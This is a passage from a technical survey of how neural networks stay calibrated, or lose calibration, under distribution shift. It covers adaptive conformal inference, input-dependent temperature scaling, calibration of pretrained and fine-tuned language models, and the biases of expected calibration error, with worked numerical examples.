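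A robot must also collect a batch of inputs in the new conditions before it can estimate any weights. The method therefore suits a fleet that moves to a new city better than a car that drives into fog.

### The true answer after every prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the requirements of overlap and an unchanged rule. Their method instead needs the true answer after each prediction, and widens or narrows the next interval accordingly. It keeps track of one number, $\alpha_t$, and uses the error at the 1 − $\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors as the half-width of interval t. After each answer it applies the update

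$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if not. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. With a target of 0.1 and $\alpha_1$ = 0.1, a miss followed by a hit gives

$$\alpha_2 = 0.1 + 0.005\,(0.1 - 1) = 0.0955, \qquad \alpha_3 = 0.0955 + 0.005\,(0.1 - 0) = 0.096.$$

A miss raises the next interval's cutoff from the 90th percentile of past errors to the 90.45th, and a hit then lowers it to the 90.4th. Nine hits undo one miss, so $\alpha_t$ stays level on average when 10% of intervals miss.

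The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. If $m_T$ is the share of misses among the first T predictions, and $\alpha_1$ is at most one half, then

$$|m_T - \alpha| \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\Bigl(1 + \frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

The proof first shows that $\alpha_t$ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Since each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by a fixed amount and each hit raises it by another, the share of misses can't stay far from its target without pushing $\alpha_t$ out of this range.

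With the numbers above, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 predictions, the miss rate could still be as high as 28%, but after 10,000 it must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%.

The guarantee doesn't apply to any single prediction. In the worst case, the robot above could miss 23 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ fell below zero and the interval became infinite. At ten predictions per second, that would take 2.3 seconds, long enough for a car to hit something. A step size of 0.05 would cut the run to three misses, but the intervals would vary widely in size even in stable conditions. Intervals can also have exactly 90% long-run coverage and still be useless, for example if they are infinite nine times out of ten and empty the tenth time.

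Gibbs and Candès prove a result about coverage at a single time step, but only when conditions follow a stable random process and change little from one step to the next. For shifts that may be large, sudden and of unknown form, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that the online approach offers coverage only on average over the stream of data.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of stock prices and the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties. Intervals with a fixed α failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed near 90%. In the election test, counties reported from east to west, and coverage with a fixed α dropped each time the results moved into a new time zone. Adaptive coverage again stayed close to its target. These figures are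 averages over 500 trading days or 300 counties, so they could mask a bad week or a run of misses in one state.

The method also worked better when the errors were suitably scaled. For stocks, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility, so that errors from calm and turbulent months were similar in size. Without this step, coverage fluctuated much more.

Adaptive conformal inference is the only remedy in this section that can respond to a concept shift such as worn brakes. However, it adjusts using the correct answers to earlier predictions, which a robot often learns late or not at all. A robot can check its estimate of the distance to a wall by driving up to it, but if it hands over control before a risky turn, it never finds out whether its own plan would have worked.

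### Temperatures that vary with the input

A robot that has just entered new conditions has only the current image to work with, and no labels or batch of inputs. Several methods for this situation build on temperature scaling. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022), Joy, Pinto and colleagues note that a single temperature usually lowers confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. They therefore train a small extra network to choose a temperature for each input, based on how typical its features are of each class.

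An engineer can also keep a single temperature and make the calibration data harder. *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021) shows that networks stay overconfident under shift after ordinary recalibration, and proposes altering the held-out images before fitting the correction. According to the later papers on per-input temperatures, this method relies on a guess about the shift and can make calibration on familiar data worse than it would be with no correction.

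**Density-aware calibration.** Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, raise the temperature for images that lie far from the training data. For each of several layers l of the network, they measure the distance $s_l$ between the image's features and those of its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The temperature is

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l,$$

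where no layer may have a negative weight, so greater distance can never lower the temperature. The weights come from ordinary held-out images, without any examples of the shift.

Suppose there is only one layer, with $w_0$ = 1 and $w_1$ = 2. An image at a distance of 0.2 gets a temperature of 1.4, and one at 0.8 gets 2.6. If the gap between the scores of two classes is 3 for both images, confidence is 90% for the first and 76% for the second. In the earlier example, fog left this gap unchanged, so a fixed temperature could not change the confidence. Density-aware calibration would change it if the fog changed the network's features, but by an amount learned from the variation among familiar images.

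Tomani and colleagues tested the method on 18 types of corruption. The ECE values in the table are averages over clean images and all five strengths of corruption.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | With density-aware calibration added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.344 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
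| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.048 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 0.305 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

Adding the method lowered the average ECE in 59 of the 60 combinations of 12 networks and five kinds of correction. The reductions ranged from almost nothing to more than 40%. The method never relied heavily on the layer that produces the final scores, which suggests that earlier layers hold information about how unfamiliar an input is that confidence alone does not capture.

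Temperatures that differ between images can also change how the images rank by confidence, which matters more for a fallback trigger than their average confidence. The method improved this ranking only slightly, raising one network's AUROC for separating ImageNet photographs from photographs of unfamiliar classes by 0.006 to 0.022, depending on the correction it was combined with.

**Energy-based calibration.** Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the overall size of the raw scores $f_i(x)$, which softmax discards. The energy of an input is

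$$F(x) = -\ln \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}.$$

Scores of 10 and 7 give the same softmax confidence as scores of 3 and 0, about 95%, but the first pair has an energy of −10.05 and the second has an energy of −3.05. In Kim and Kwon's tests, energy was usually lower for correct predictions on familiar images than for wrong predictions or unfamiliar images.

They fit one bell curve to the energies of correct predictions and another to the energies of wrong ones. The calibration data include photographs of textures that belong to none of the classes, and every prediction on these counts as wrong. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the heights of the two curves at the energy of the new input, the temperature is

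$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1 + \theta_2 P_2,$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature and the θs are fitted constants. With $T_0$ = 2 and both constants equal to 2, heights of 0.4 and 0.1 give a temperature of 1.4, while heights of 0.1 and 0.4 give 2.6.

Neither method removes the extreme confidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs in ReLU networks far from the training data. Density-aware calibration normalizes the features before it measures distances, so the distances and the temperature have an upper limit, but the gap between the scores can grow indefinitely. In the energy-based method, both bell curves are close to zero at extreme energies, so the temperature returns to $T_0$.

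### A prior that depends on the new input

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, the arrival of an unusual input does not change the distribution over the weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change this by letting the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. With two classes, their prior is proportional to

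$$p^*(1-p^*)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a network with the given weights assigns to one of the classes on training input i, and p* is the same probability on the new input. The factor for the new input is 0.25 if p* is 0.5 and 0.0099 if p* is 0.99. The prior therefore favours weights that leave the new prediction undecided, by a factor of about 25 in this comparison. Near the training data, many labelled examples outweigh this one factor. Further away, the labels may leave the prediction open, so the factor has more influence.

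Computing a new posterior for every input would be slow, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network that takes features of the training data and the new input, and produces a bell curve over the weights of the main network's last layer. Training this second network requires examples of shifted data, which are normally unavailable, so they create substitutes by drawing many small random samples from the training set, often of 20 examples. Small samples differ from the full set by chance.

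They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the new conditions, as long as every kind of input in those conditions also appears in the training data. The number required can be enormous. If a condition makes up 10% of the training data and 90% of the new data, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains at least 18 examples of it is less than one in a quadrillion. The proof therefore gives little assurance that any of a few hundred samples will match a shift of this size.

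Slavutsky and Blei measured their method's calibration only in a simulation with one input feature and 500 training examples, none with values between 0.3 and 0.7. When the test data included those values, the method's calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.018 to 0.099 for three other distance-based methods, including SNGP. On corrupted photographs, faces and tables of measurements, they report accuracy or prediction error but not calibration. In those tests, about 10% of the training data came from the shifted conditions, and they did not compare the method with deep ensembles. The method is promising, but there is no evidence yet that it keeps a network calibrated on real data.

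### A test on eight natural shifts

Most of the evidence for per-input temperatures comes from synthetic corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether the results hold under natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight image classification tasks, using five training methods, and tested ten corrections applied after training. Besides the mammograms and tissue slides, the tasks included chest X-rays and eye scans from other hospitals, animals photographed at new locations, and classes whose test images showed different subtypes from the training images, such as other breeds. In the most extreme shift, networks trained on photographs classified drawings and paintings.

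Researchers noticed that comparisons between energy-based calibration and older methods were unfair, because only the energy-based method had access to unrelated images, which were photographs of textures. They gave the older methods the same photographs, labelled with equal probability for every class, and also tested the energy-based method without them.

Corrections that used unrelated images gave significantly better calibration under shift than those that did not, with no significant differences among the corrections that used them. Plain temperature scaling with texture photographs did at least as well as energy-based calibration, even though textures look nothing like mammograms. About one unrelated image for every ten ordinary calibration images usually gave a good balance between familiar and shifted data. The tests compare ranks across tasks and networks, so they show that the benefit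 was consistent but not how large it was.

For temperature scaling, the explanation may be that including unrelated images when fitting the temperature lowers confidence on every image, without helping the classifier recognize fog. The earlier classifier, with a constant gap of 3 and an accuracy of 80%, had a best temperature of 2.16. If one unrelated image is added for every ten ordinary ones, with the same gap and labels split evenly between the two classes, the best average confidence becomes (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1 = 77%, and the temperature rises to 2.45. If fog then lowers accuracy to 60%, overconfidence is 17 percentage points instead of 20, but the classifier is now underconfident by 3 points on familiar images.

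Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of tradeoff on five of the eight tasks. Corrections that used unrelated images gave much lower errors under shift, but sometimes substantially higher errors on familiar data. For a robot, those higher errors would mean more needless handovers in ordinary conditions. With two classes, an engineer could get the same effect on a fallback trigger by raising its threshold.

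Density-aware calibration was much less reliable here than on synthetic corruptions. It helped substantially on mammograms from different scanners, made little difference on several tasks, and made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with some of the other corrections.

Changing the training procedure helped when no correction followed. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularization penalizes predictions that concentrate on one class. Together, they cut the ECE under shift by 50% relative to ordinary training on the two tasks with new subtypes. They also gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. Neither worked as consistently alone. When a correction followed, the choice of training procedure made no consistent difference.

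Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than their members, whichever correction was used. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower calibration error under shift, while fitting one temperature after averaging gave lower error on unshifted data for most tasks. This agrees with the earlier finding that averaging calibrated networks makes predictions underconfident. When shift lowers accuracy, that underconfidence offsets some of the resulting overconfidence.

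Using unrelated images, which helped single networks, often made ensembles less well calibrated. Their calibration under shift worsened on the eye scans, mammograms and tissue slides, and it worsened even more on familiar data. Averaging and unrelated images both lower confidence, so using both may lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend plain temperature scaling of each member for ensembles, and texture photographs only for single networks.

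The same patterns largely held for networks that started from large pretrained models instead of random weights. Temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks. Pretraining also lowered calibration error substantially, and ensembles of pretrained networks had the best calibration overall. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a network of the same design was better calibrated when it started from pretrained weights, so size does not explain the advantage of pretraining.

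## 2021 to 2026: large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a network pretrained on a very large collection of images or text. They either fine-tune it for their task or leave it unchanged and train only a small output layer. Many recent robot policies also start from pretrained models. Roschewitz and colleagues found that image classifiers built from pretrained models were better calibrated under natural shifts than classifiers trained from scratch. Some newer models have a lower ECE after a shift than before it, partly because they are underconfident on familiar data, like many of the ensembles described earlier.

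### Early evidence of better calibration

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that more accurate networks were often worse calibrated, but by 2021 this no longer held for the best image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, were both accurate and well calibrated. MLP-Mixer, which also uses no convolutions, was too. ECE generally rose with stronger corruption in all families, but more slowly in these two. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on familiar photographs but a lower one under strong corruption.

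The amount of pretraining data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECE on ImageNet was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The researchers suspected that network design mattered more, although the model families also differed in how they were trained.

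They also asked how much a small difference in ECE matters to a user who can refuse predictions at a fixed penalty. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the other but an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate model gave the user a lower total penalty at any refusal rate up to 70%.

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) added uncertainty methods to pretrained models for images and text. They used BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, and replaced the last layer with either SNGP's Gaussian process or a layer that models noise in the labels. These additions lowered the average ECE by about 3 percentage points on shifted images and by a similar amount on text. With about the same amount of computation, one larger model tended to do better overall than an ensemble of four smaller ones, which agrees with Abe and colleagues' findings.

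In these tests, models pretrained on more images were better calibrated, which seems to conflict with Minderer and colleagues' result. The difference may come from temperature scaling, which removes average overconfidence or underconfidence. Tran and colleagues measured their models without it.

### Newer models with low confidence

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's ECE was higher because it was underconfident, as were BEiT and EVA.

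On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Across 19 types of synthetic corruption, all the models became less accurate as the corruption grew stronger, but ECE again fell for the newer models and rose for the older ones.

Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest corruption strengths. Three corrections more flexible than temperature scaling also worsened EVA's calibration at these strengths. On ImageNet-V2, EVA was again better calibrated without any of these corrections.

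### The effect of the starting point

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose a model is underconfident by u percentage points on familiar data, and a shift raises its confidence relative to its accuracy by d points. Its overconfidence after the shift is d − u, with a negative value meaning underconfidence. If an engineer had first corrected the model by adding u points to its confidence, its overconfidence after the shift would be d. Two conditions follow:

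$$|d-u| < u \iff 0 < d < 2u, \qquad\qquad d > |d-u| \iff d > \tfrac{u}{2}.$$

The first condition means that the uncorrected model looks better calibrated after the shift than before it if d is less than twice u. The second means that the correction does harm when d exceeds half of u. The table shows a hypothetical model that is underconfident by 9 points on familiar data.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | Overconfidence, uncorrected | Confidence, corrected | Overconfidence, corrected |
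|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Mild shift | 76% | 70% | −6 | 79% | +3 |
| Moderate shift | 60% | 60% | 0 | 69% | +9 |
| Severe shift | 40% | 55% | +15 | 64% | +24 |

Without correction, the model's confidence falls too slowly throughout the shift. Between familiar data and the moderate shift, accuracy drops by 26 points but confidence drops by only 17. The model appears to become better calibrated over this range only because it was 9 points underconfident on familiar data. Beyond the moderate shift, its calibration gets worse.

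The ImageNet-V2 results fit this explanation. If the newer models were still underconfident there and the older ones were overconfident throughout, confidence rose relative to accuracy by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer models and by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. These ranges overlap, so the two groups may differ on this mild shift mostly because their calibration already differed before it.

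The newer models do seem to have an advantage under stronger shifts. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer models than in the older ones. After correction, which removes most of the initial underconfidence, the newer models still had a lower ECE, even under severe shift. However, one of the severe tests, ImageNet-A, was unfair to the older group because its makers chose photographs that a 50-layer ResNet misclassifies, and one of the three older models was a network of that design.

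The arithmetic also simplifies temperature scaling, which does not add the same amount to every confidence. With two classes, a temperature of 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.9 by 9 points, to 0.99, and a confidence of 0.7 by 14 points, to 0.84. Shifted images tend to produce more of these mid-range confidences, so the correction can overshoot even when a model is still underconfident on those images before scaling. This may have happened to ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, where Hekler and colleagues describe it as underconfident but found that temperature scaling raised its ECE.

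### When low confidence protects a user

If a model is underconfident on familiar data, a fallback trigger based on its confidence has a safety margin under shift. Suppose a robot acts on predictions with at least 0.9 confidence and otherwise hands over control, and that on familiar data, predictions at exactly 0.9 are right 97% of the time. If a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy by 5 points, predictions at 0.9 are still right 92% of the time. However, the underconfidence also makes the robot hand over control unnecessarily more often in ordinary conditions.

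An engineer can deliberately create the same margin by raising a calibrated model's threshold, to 0.97 in this example. Either way, the margin does not grow as the shift becomes more severe.

If nobody chose the margin, it is a by-product of how the model was built, and an update can remove it without changing accuracy. Low ECE after a shift does not show whether the model responded to the shift or was already underconfident enough to hide the shift's effect. Comparing the signed error before and after the shift distinguishes the two cases. In the table, the signed error rises by 9 points between familiar data and the moderate shift, with or without the correction. Ensembles that are underconfident because of averaging need the same check.

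### Images unlike the pretraining data

Pretrained models can stay well calibrated on images that would be a large shift for a network trained only on ImageNet. *M-PFT* (2026) reports the calibration of models that match images with text on new photographs, difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The average ECE was 0.039 without tuning, 0.030 after ordinary tuning of the text prompts and 0.020 with a new tuning method. Sketches and artworks are common on the web, so these models were probably pretrained on many similar images, and the shift may have been smaller for them than the names of the test sets suggest.

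The advantage of the newer image models did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of their six models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. They applied 15 types of corruption to the skin photographs. Every model's ECE rose with its error rate, as in older studies. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under these corruptions.

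Hekler and colleagues attribute the robustness on ImageNet to training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data. Pretraining on a larger collection cannot be the whole explanation, because their older vision transformer was also pretrained on one. The newer models also differed in design, data augmentation and other training details, and the team did not vary these separately. Tran and colleagues had noticed a related pattern in 2022, when their models tended to be less reliable on satellite images and tissue slides, which differ most from the photographs used in pretraining.

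Lehmann and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from satellite images. They kept 16 encoders fixed and, for each of four classification tasks, trained a linear output layer on each encoder's features. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last was a simple baseline whose features were not learned. The table shows average ECE under five levels of simulated cloud.

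| Encoders pretrained on | No added cloud | Cloud level 3 | Cloud level 3, after temperature scaling | Cloud level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.39 |

Average accuracy over all the encoders fell from 84% without added cloud to 34% at cloud level 3 and 15% at level 5, and almost every model became overconfident. Encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more accurate under shift than the others, and their calibration was worse. The two groups also differed in design and size, so the pretraining images may not be the cause.

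Two of the encoders show why the direction of the initial calibration error matters. Without added cloud, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all, 0.064, and Prithvi had 0.062. At cloud level 3, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE, 0.09, and Prithvi had one of the highest, 0.59. Temperature scaling raised Swin-Tiny's ECE at this cloud level by 0.069 and lowered Prithvi's by 0.066, which suggests that Swin-Tiny was initially underconfident and Prithvi overconfident. Even after temperature scaling, Swin-Tiny's ECE was about 0.16, well below the average for either group, so its initial underconfidence does not explain all of its advantage.

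Minderer and colleagues found that the image models best calibrated on familiar photographs tended to stay the best calibrated under shift. That pattern did not hold among the 16 encoders, whose ranking by ECE without added cloud had almost no relation to their ranking at cloud level 3.

**Other output layers.** Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear output layer with a Gaussian process. Accuracy was comparable, and the signed error under heavy cloud was roughly half as large, but ECE without added cloud tripled from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lower confidence on all images could explain part of the improvement under heavy cloud, but probably not all of it. Even if the linear layer was overconfident by 3.6 points on clear images and the Gaussian process underconfident by 10.8, the difference would be 14.4 points, whereas halving the error at cloud level 5, where the average ECE was about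 0.50, removed about 25 points.

Deep ensembles helped only partially at level 3, and for some encoders they did harm at level 5. Each ensemble consisted of five linear layers on the same unchanged encoder, so its members shared the encoder's errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained encoders. Ensembles that share an encoder can still help on familiar data. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, trained ten larger output networks on one pretrained encoder to label every pixel of a street scene. On ordinary scenes, this gave the best calibration of the methods they compared, but with slightly lower accuracy and much slower predictions.

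Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions on clear satellite images raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to almost nothing as cloud thickened. Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason in the encoders' features. Corruption changed the features less in encoders pretrained on satellite images than in the others, although it destroyed as much useful information, so the output layer received little signal that the image was corrupted. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders, and Panopticon is an exception. Its features changed little, but it was the least overconfident of the 15 by the team's measure of confident errors.

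### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning can turn a well-calibrated language model into an overconfident one before any shift occurs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, tuning raised average accuracy from 68% to 72% but also average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE further, to 0.22. The combined effect of tuning and chat format varied greatly between models, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for the largest Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma model.

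In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, and then tested it on three sets of new kinds of questions. The average confidence in the table is accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | ECE with early-model training |
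|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 0.065 | 99% | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 92.4% | 0.067 | 99% | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.8% | 0.183 | 98% | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 72.1% | 0.254 | 97% | 0.125 |

The model's accuracy fell by more than 20 points from the first row to the last, but its confidence stayed close to 100%, so its ECE was almost as large as its error rate on every set.

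Little of this seems to be due to the shift itself. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model directly on ARC-Challenge, its ECE there was 0.172, compared with 0.183 after training on the easier questions. On SciQ the figures were 0.064 and 0.067. The harder questions exposed overconfidence that fine-tuning had already produced. A test on ARC-Easy alone would have missed most of it, because a model that is right 93% of the time can be overconfident by at most 7 points on average.

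Xie and colleagues' remedy uses the observation that a model is often best calibrated early in fine-tuning, when its accuracy is still slightly below its peak. They save a copy of the model at that point, restart training and penalize predictions that move far from the copy's. A second penalty uses the copy's features in a similar way. This roughly halved the ECE on the two hardest sets but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points. Even with this training, ECE was about seven times higher on CommonsenseQA than on ARC-Easy.

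Other researchers train models to state their confidence as a number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that write out their reasoning before answering, training them to state one confidence before the reasoning and another after the answer. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, training pushes the first number towards 0.75 in all eight. It pushes the second towards 1 in the six successful attempts and towards 0 in the other two. Compared with methods that ask for confidence only once, *CALIBER* had the lowest ECE on two unfamiliar sets of questions, one of difficult science and one of trivia. On a third set, of short factual questions, it was competitive but not the best.

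Corrections fitted to familiar questions can fail on new ones, as temperature scaling did for EVA. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way to estimate confidence from whether a model's answers agree. One version had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the model's uncorrected probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. Another version did better under shift and reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed.

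A model can also adapt its stated confidence as it receives new questions. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks a model whether its own answer is correct and records the probability it assigns to "True". When the type of question changes, the method trains the model to state a confidence closer to that probability. It needs no labeled answers, and it reduced ECE by 56% to 78% in four small models.

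The method uses no labels, so it depends on the assumption that the probability of "True" is better calibrated than the confidence the model states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results on MMLU support this for all six of their tuned models, but the margins vary widely. For the largest Llama model in chat format, the ECE was 0.11 for the probability of "True" and 0.41 for stated percentages. For the smallest Gemma model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.71, so training its stated confidence to match the probability of "True" would still leave it badly overconfident.

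## 2019 to 2026: what the benchmarks can and cannot show

Many comparisons in the previous sections rest on differences in ECE, some only one or two percentage points. Differences that small can come from the size of the test set or from how researchers group predictions into bins. Most of the test sets also consist of separate still images, whereas a robot receives a continuous stream of images that depends on its own movements.

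### Sampling error in the ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Suppose a group contains 20 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8 and an 80% chance of being right. On average 16 are right, but 14 or 18 would be unremarkable, and the ECE counts a surplus of correct predictions as an error just like a shortfall. If X is the number of correct predictions, the average gap between accuracy and confidence is

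$$E\left|\frac{X}{20}-0.8\right| \approx 0.07, \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(20,\,0.8).$$

A perfectly calibrated model with many such groups therefore has an ECE of about 0.07. The ECE falls to about 0.023 with 200 predictions per group and to about 0.007 with 2,000.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The usual ECE with 15 groups was systematically too high across a million samples of 200 predictions each. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, because when a group's real gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, any sampling error increases the ECE. When the real gap is large, sampling error makes the measured gap sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and these errors mostly cancel.

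Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward in small samples. This can look like a loss of calibration under shift, because data from new conditions are often scarce. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tests eye-disease classifiers on 42,670 scans from the same collection as the training data and 2,929 scans from India. A perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy on both sets would have an average ECE of about 0.006 on the larger set and 0.023 on the smaller one, if its predictions were split into 15 groups of equal size. Lower accuracy increases the bias, because in groups of the same size, calibrated predictions at a confidence of 0.6 have more than twice the sampling error of those at 0.95.

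The bias has a limit. With M groups and n independent predictions, sampling adds on average no more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}$$

to the ECE. This is 0.019 for 15 groups and 10,000 predictions, and 0.036 for the 2,929 scans from India. An ECE that rises from 0.03 to 0.3 on a test set of 10,000 photographs therefore reflects a real change, but a difference of 0.01 between two methods on a small set may not.

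Roelofs and colleagues recommend dividing predictions into groups of equal size, and either subtracting the expected sampling error or adapting the number of groups to the data. For ten image classifiers, they used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the best method, as judged by fitted calibration curves, for three of the ten classifiers, while choosing by their adaptive version gave the best method for seven.

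### The choice of groups

Larger groups reduce sampling error, but they can hide miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that with unlimited data, grouping can only lower the measured error. In an extreme case, a model can appear perfectly calibrated for a given set of groups while its true calibration error is at least 0.49. A recalibrated network on ImageNet had a measured calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 groups, but finer groups showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

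*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which errors in opposite directions cancel. It is the last row of the table below, which compares three hypothetical classifiers with 1,000 predictions each. The ordinary ECE groups predictions into ten confidence ranges of equal width, while the exact version treats every confidence value separately. The last column gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions.

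| Classifier | Predictions | ECE, ten groups | ECE, exact | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence | 1,000 at 0.80, of which 800 right | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Informative confidence | 500 at 0.95, of which 475 right; 500 at 0.65, of which 325 right | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Cancelling errors | 550 at 0.58, all right; 450 at 0.52, all wrong | 0.003 | 0.465 | 1.00 |

Ordinary ECE is practically the same for all three classifiers. The one with constant confidence is useless for triggering a fallback, since any threshold accepts either every prediction or none. The one with cancelling errors is badly miscalibrated, yet a threshold of 0.55 would catch all its wrong predictions.

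The choice of measure can also change which recalibration method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 using 32 versions of the calibration error, which differed in how they grouped predictions, whether they treated each class separately, and whether they counted only the top prediction. Six of the eight methods came first on at least one version. Temperature scaling came first only on the ordinary ECE and three close variants. The test used one type of network and no distribution shift, and rankings do not show how large the differences were. Still, the result is a reason to distrust claims that one method is best when the evidence is a narrow lead in ECE.

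### Comparing methods on equal terms

A method may look better only because its confidence happens to start at a better level. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) therefore argues that researchers should compare log loss only after fitting a temperature to every method, including ensembles. In one ImageNet test, each member of an ensemble received a differently cropped or flipped copy of the photograph. Compared with using unaltered photographs, this made the ensemble's log loss worse before temperature scaling but better after it. Scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods. After scaling, ordinary single networks matched variational inference, dropout and a version of the Laplace approximation on several network designs.

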